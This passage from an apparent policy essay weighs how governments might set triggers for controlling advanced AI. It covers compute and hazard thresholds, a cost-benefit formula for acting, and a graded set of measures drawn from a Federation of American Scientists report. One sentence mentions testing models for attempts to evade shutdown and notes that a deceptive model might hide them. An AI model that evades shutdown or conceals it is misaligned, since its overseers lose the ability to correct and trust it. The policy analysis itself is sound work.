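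| Hazard level, such as Critical | Fairly, if the test is well defined | Yes, with access to the model | Too late for dangers nobody tests |
| Three properties together | No | Yes, with access to the model and its tools | Too early, since current models may qualify |
| A rival's bid for dominance | No | Barely, even with good intelligence | Either, and an early attack could start a war |

Compute is the only trigger in the table that a foreign government could check, even partly, without testing the model, which makes it the best candidate for a treaty. Hazard levels are better suited to domestic law, where officials can demand access. Neither trigger is a test for AGI, and a government that used both would still have to decide how to treat a small, efficient model that scored high on everything except the hazard tests.

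How much an error matters also depends on what the trigger sets off. Let p be the probability that a system is as dangerous as officials fear, L the loss if it is and they do nothing, and F the cost of acting against a system that turns out to be harmless. Acting is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + L)

If L is 100, demanding better security (F = 1) makes sense once p exceeds about 1 per cent, while seizing the company (F = 50) requires p to exceed 33 per cent. The formula assumes that either measure would prevent the whole loss, which overstates what better security would achieve. Still, it shows why a government can respond to weak evidence if it starts with measures that have a low F, and why a single trigger for complete control needs much better evidence than anyone is likely to have.

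### Control one hazard at a time

Officials could drop the search for an AGI trigger and respond separately to each danger as it appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises five national security problems that RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd said AGI might cause. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power between states, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, become an actor with its own agency, or make the international system less stable.

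These problems would call for different warning signs. Testers could measure whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology. They could also look for attempts to evade shutdown, though a deceptive model might hide them. But no test of a model can reveal a slow shift in economic power, because that depends on how widely the technology is adopted. Even a false belief that a rival was about to build an AGI could cause instability. One threshold could not cover all five problems, so there is a good case for several.

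The Federation's January 2026 report came out of a meeting at the US Capitol the previous September, with about 80 participants from government, industry, universities and other organisations. They broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on a single milestone, and several doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI was feasible. The Federation suggests that agencies watch for three capabilities in particular: automating a significant part of research and development, operating autonomously over long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. (The Future of Life Institute funded the report and also publishes Aguirre's essay, so the two are not entirely independent.)

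By the autumn of 2026, the first two signs had partly appeared, judging by Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and METR's time horizons. The third is harder to judge from outside. The Pentagon had Claude on its classified networks, but this alone does not show that Claude influenced important decisions. "Significant", "long" and "meaningfully" are also too vague for an official to enforce. Each sign would need a number and a test, or people would argue over whether it had appeared, just as they argue over what counts as AGI.

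Smaller arguments are easier to settle, however, and officials could attach a proportionate measure to each result. They might require incident reports and better security when AI leads a tenth of a developer's research, government testing before release when it leads half, and limits on access once a model can attack well-defended networks. A court could review each step separately, and officials could reverse a mistake, as Commerce did after 18 days in June. The Federation also proposes a central office, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence on AI risks, and secure channels for companies to report problems without fear of punishment. Companies are much more likely to use these channels if a bad test result leads to stricter security than if it leads to nationalisation.

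For public safety, this could largely replace an AGI trigger. It would leave some gaps, because officials can set hazard thresholds only for dangers they have imagined, and a general system might cause harm by combining abilities that each look acceptable. The meeting's participants expected new abilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal, which is a reason to test frequently rather than rely on a fixed list of hazards.

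Restrictions on specific capabilities would be a poor replacement for an AGI threshold if the government wanted sole possession. Restricting cyberattack or biology capabilities limits what customers can do with a model, but it does not give the government the weights or stop a rival from building an equivalent. Restrictions could accumulate, though, and a model that crossed the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research might end up with so few permitted users that the government controlled access to it almost completely, without ever declaring it an AGI. Officials would still need separate legal authority to take the weights from the developer.

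They would also have to keep extending the restrictions to other models. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were close behind the leading models on cyberattack skills. If that gap stayed as small, an American restriction on the first model to cross a hazard threshold would be out of date within months.
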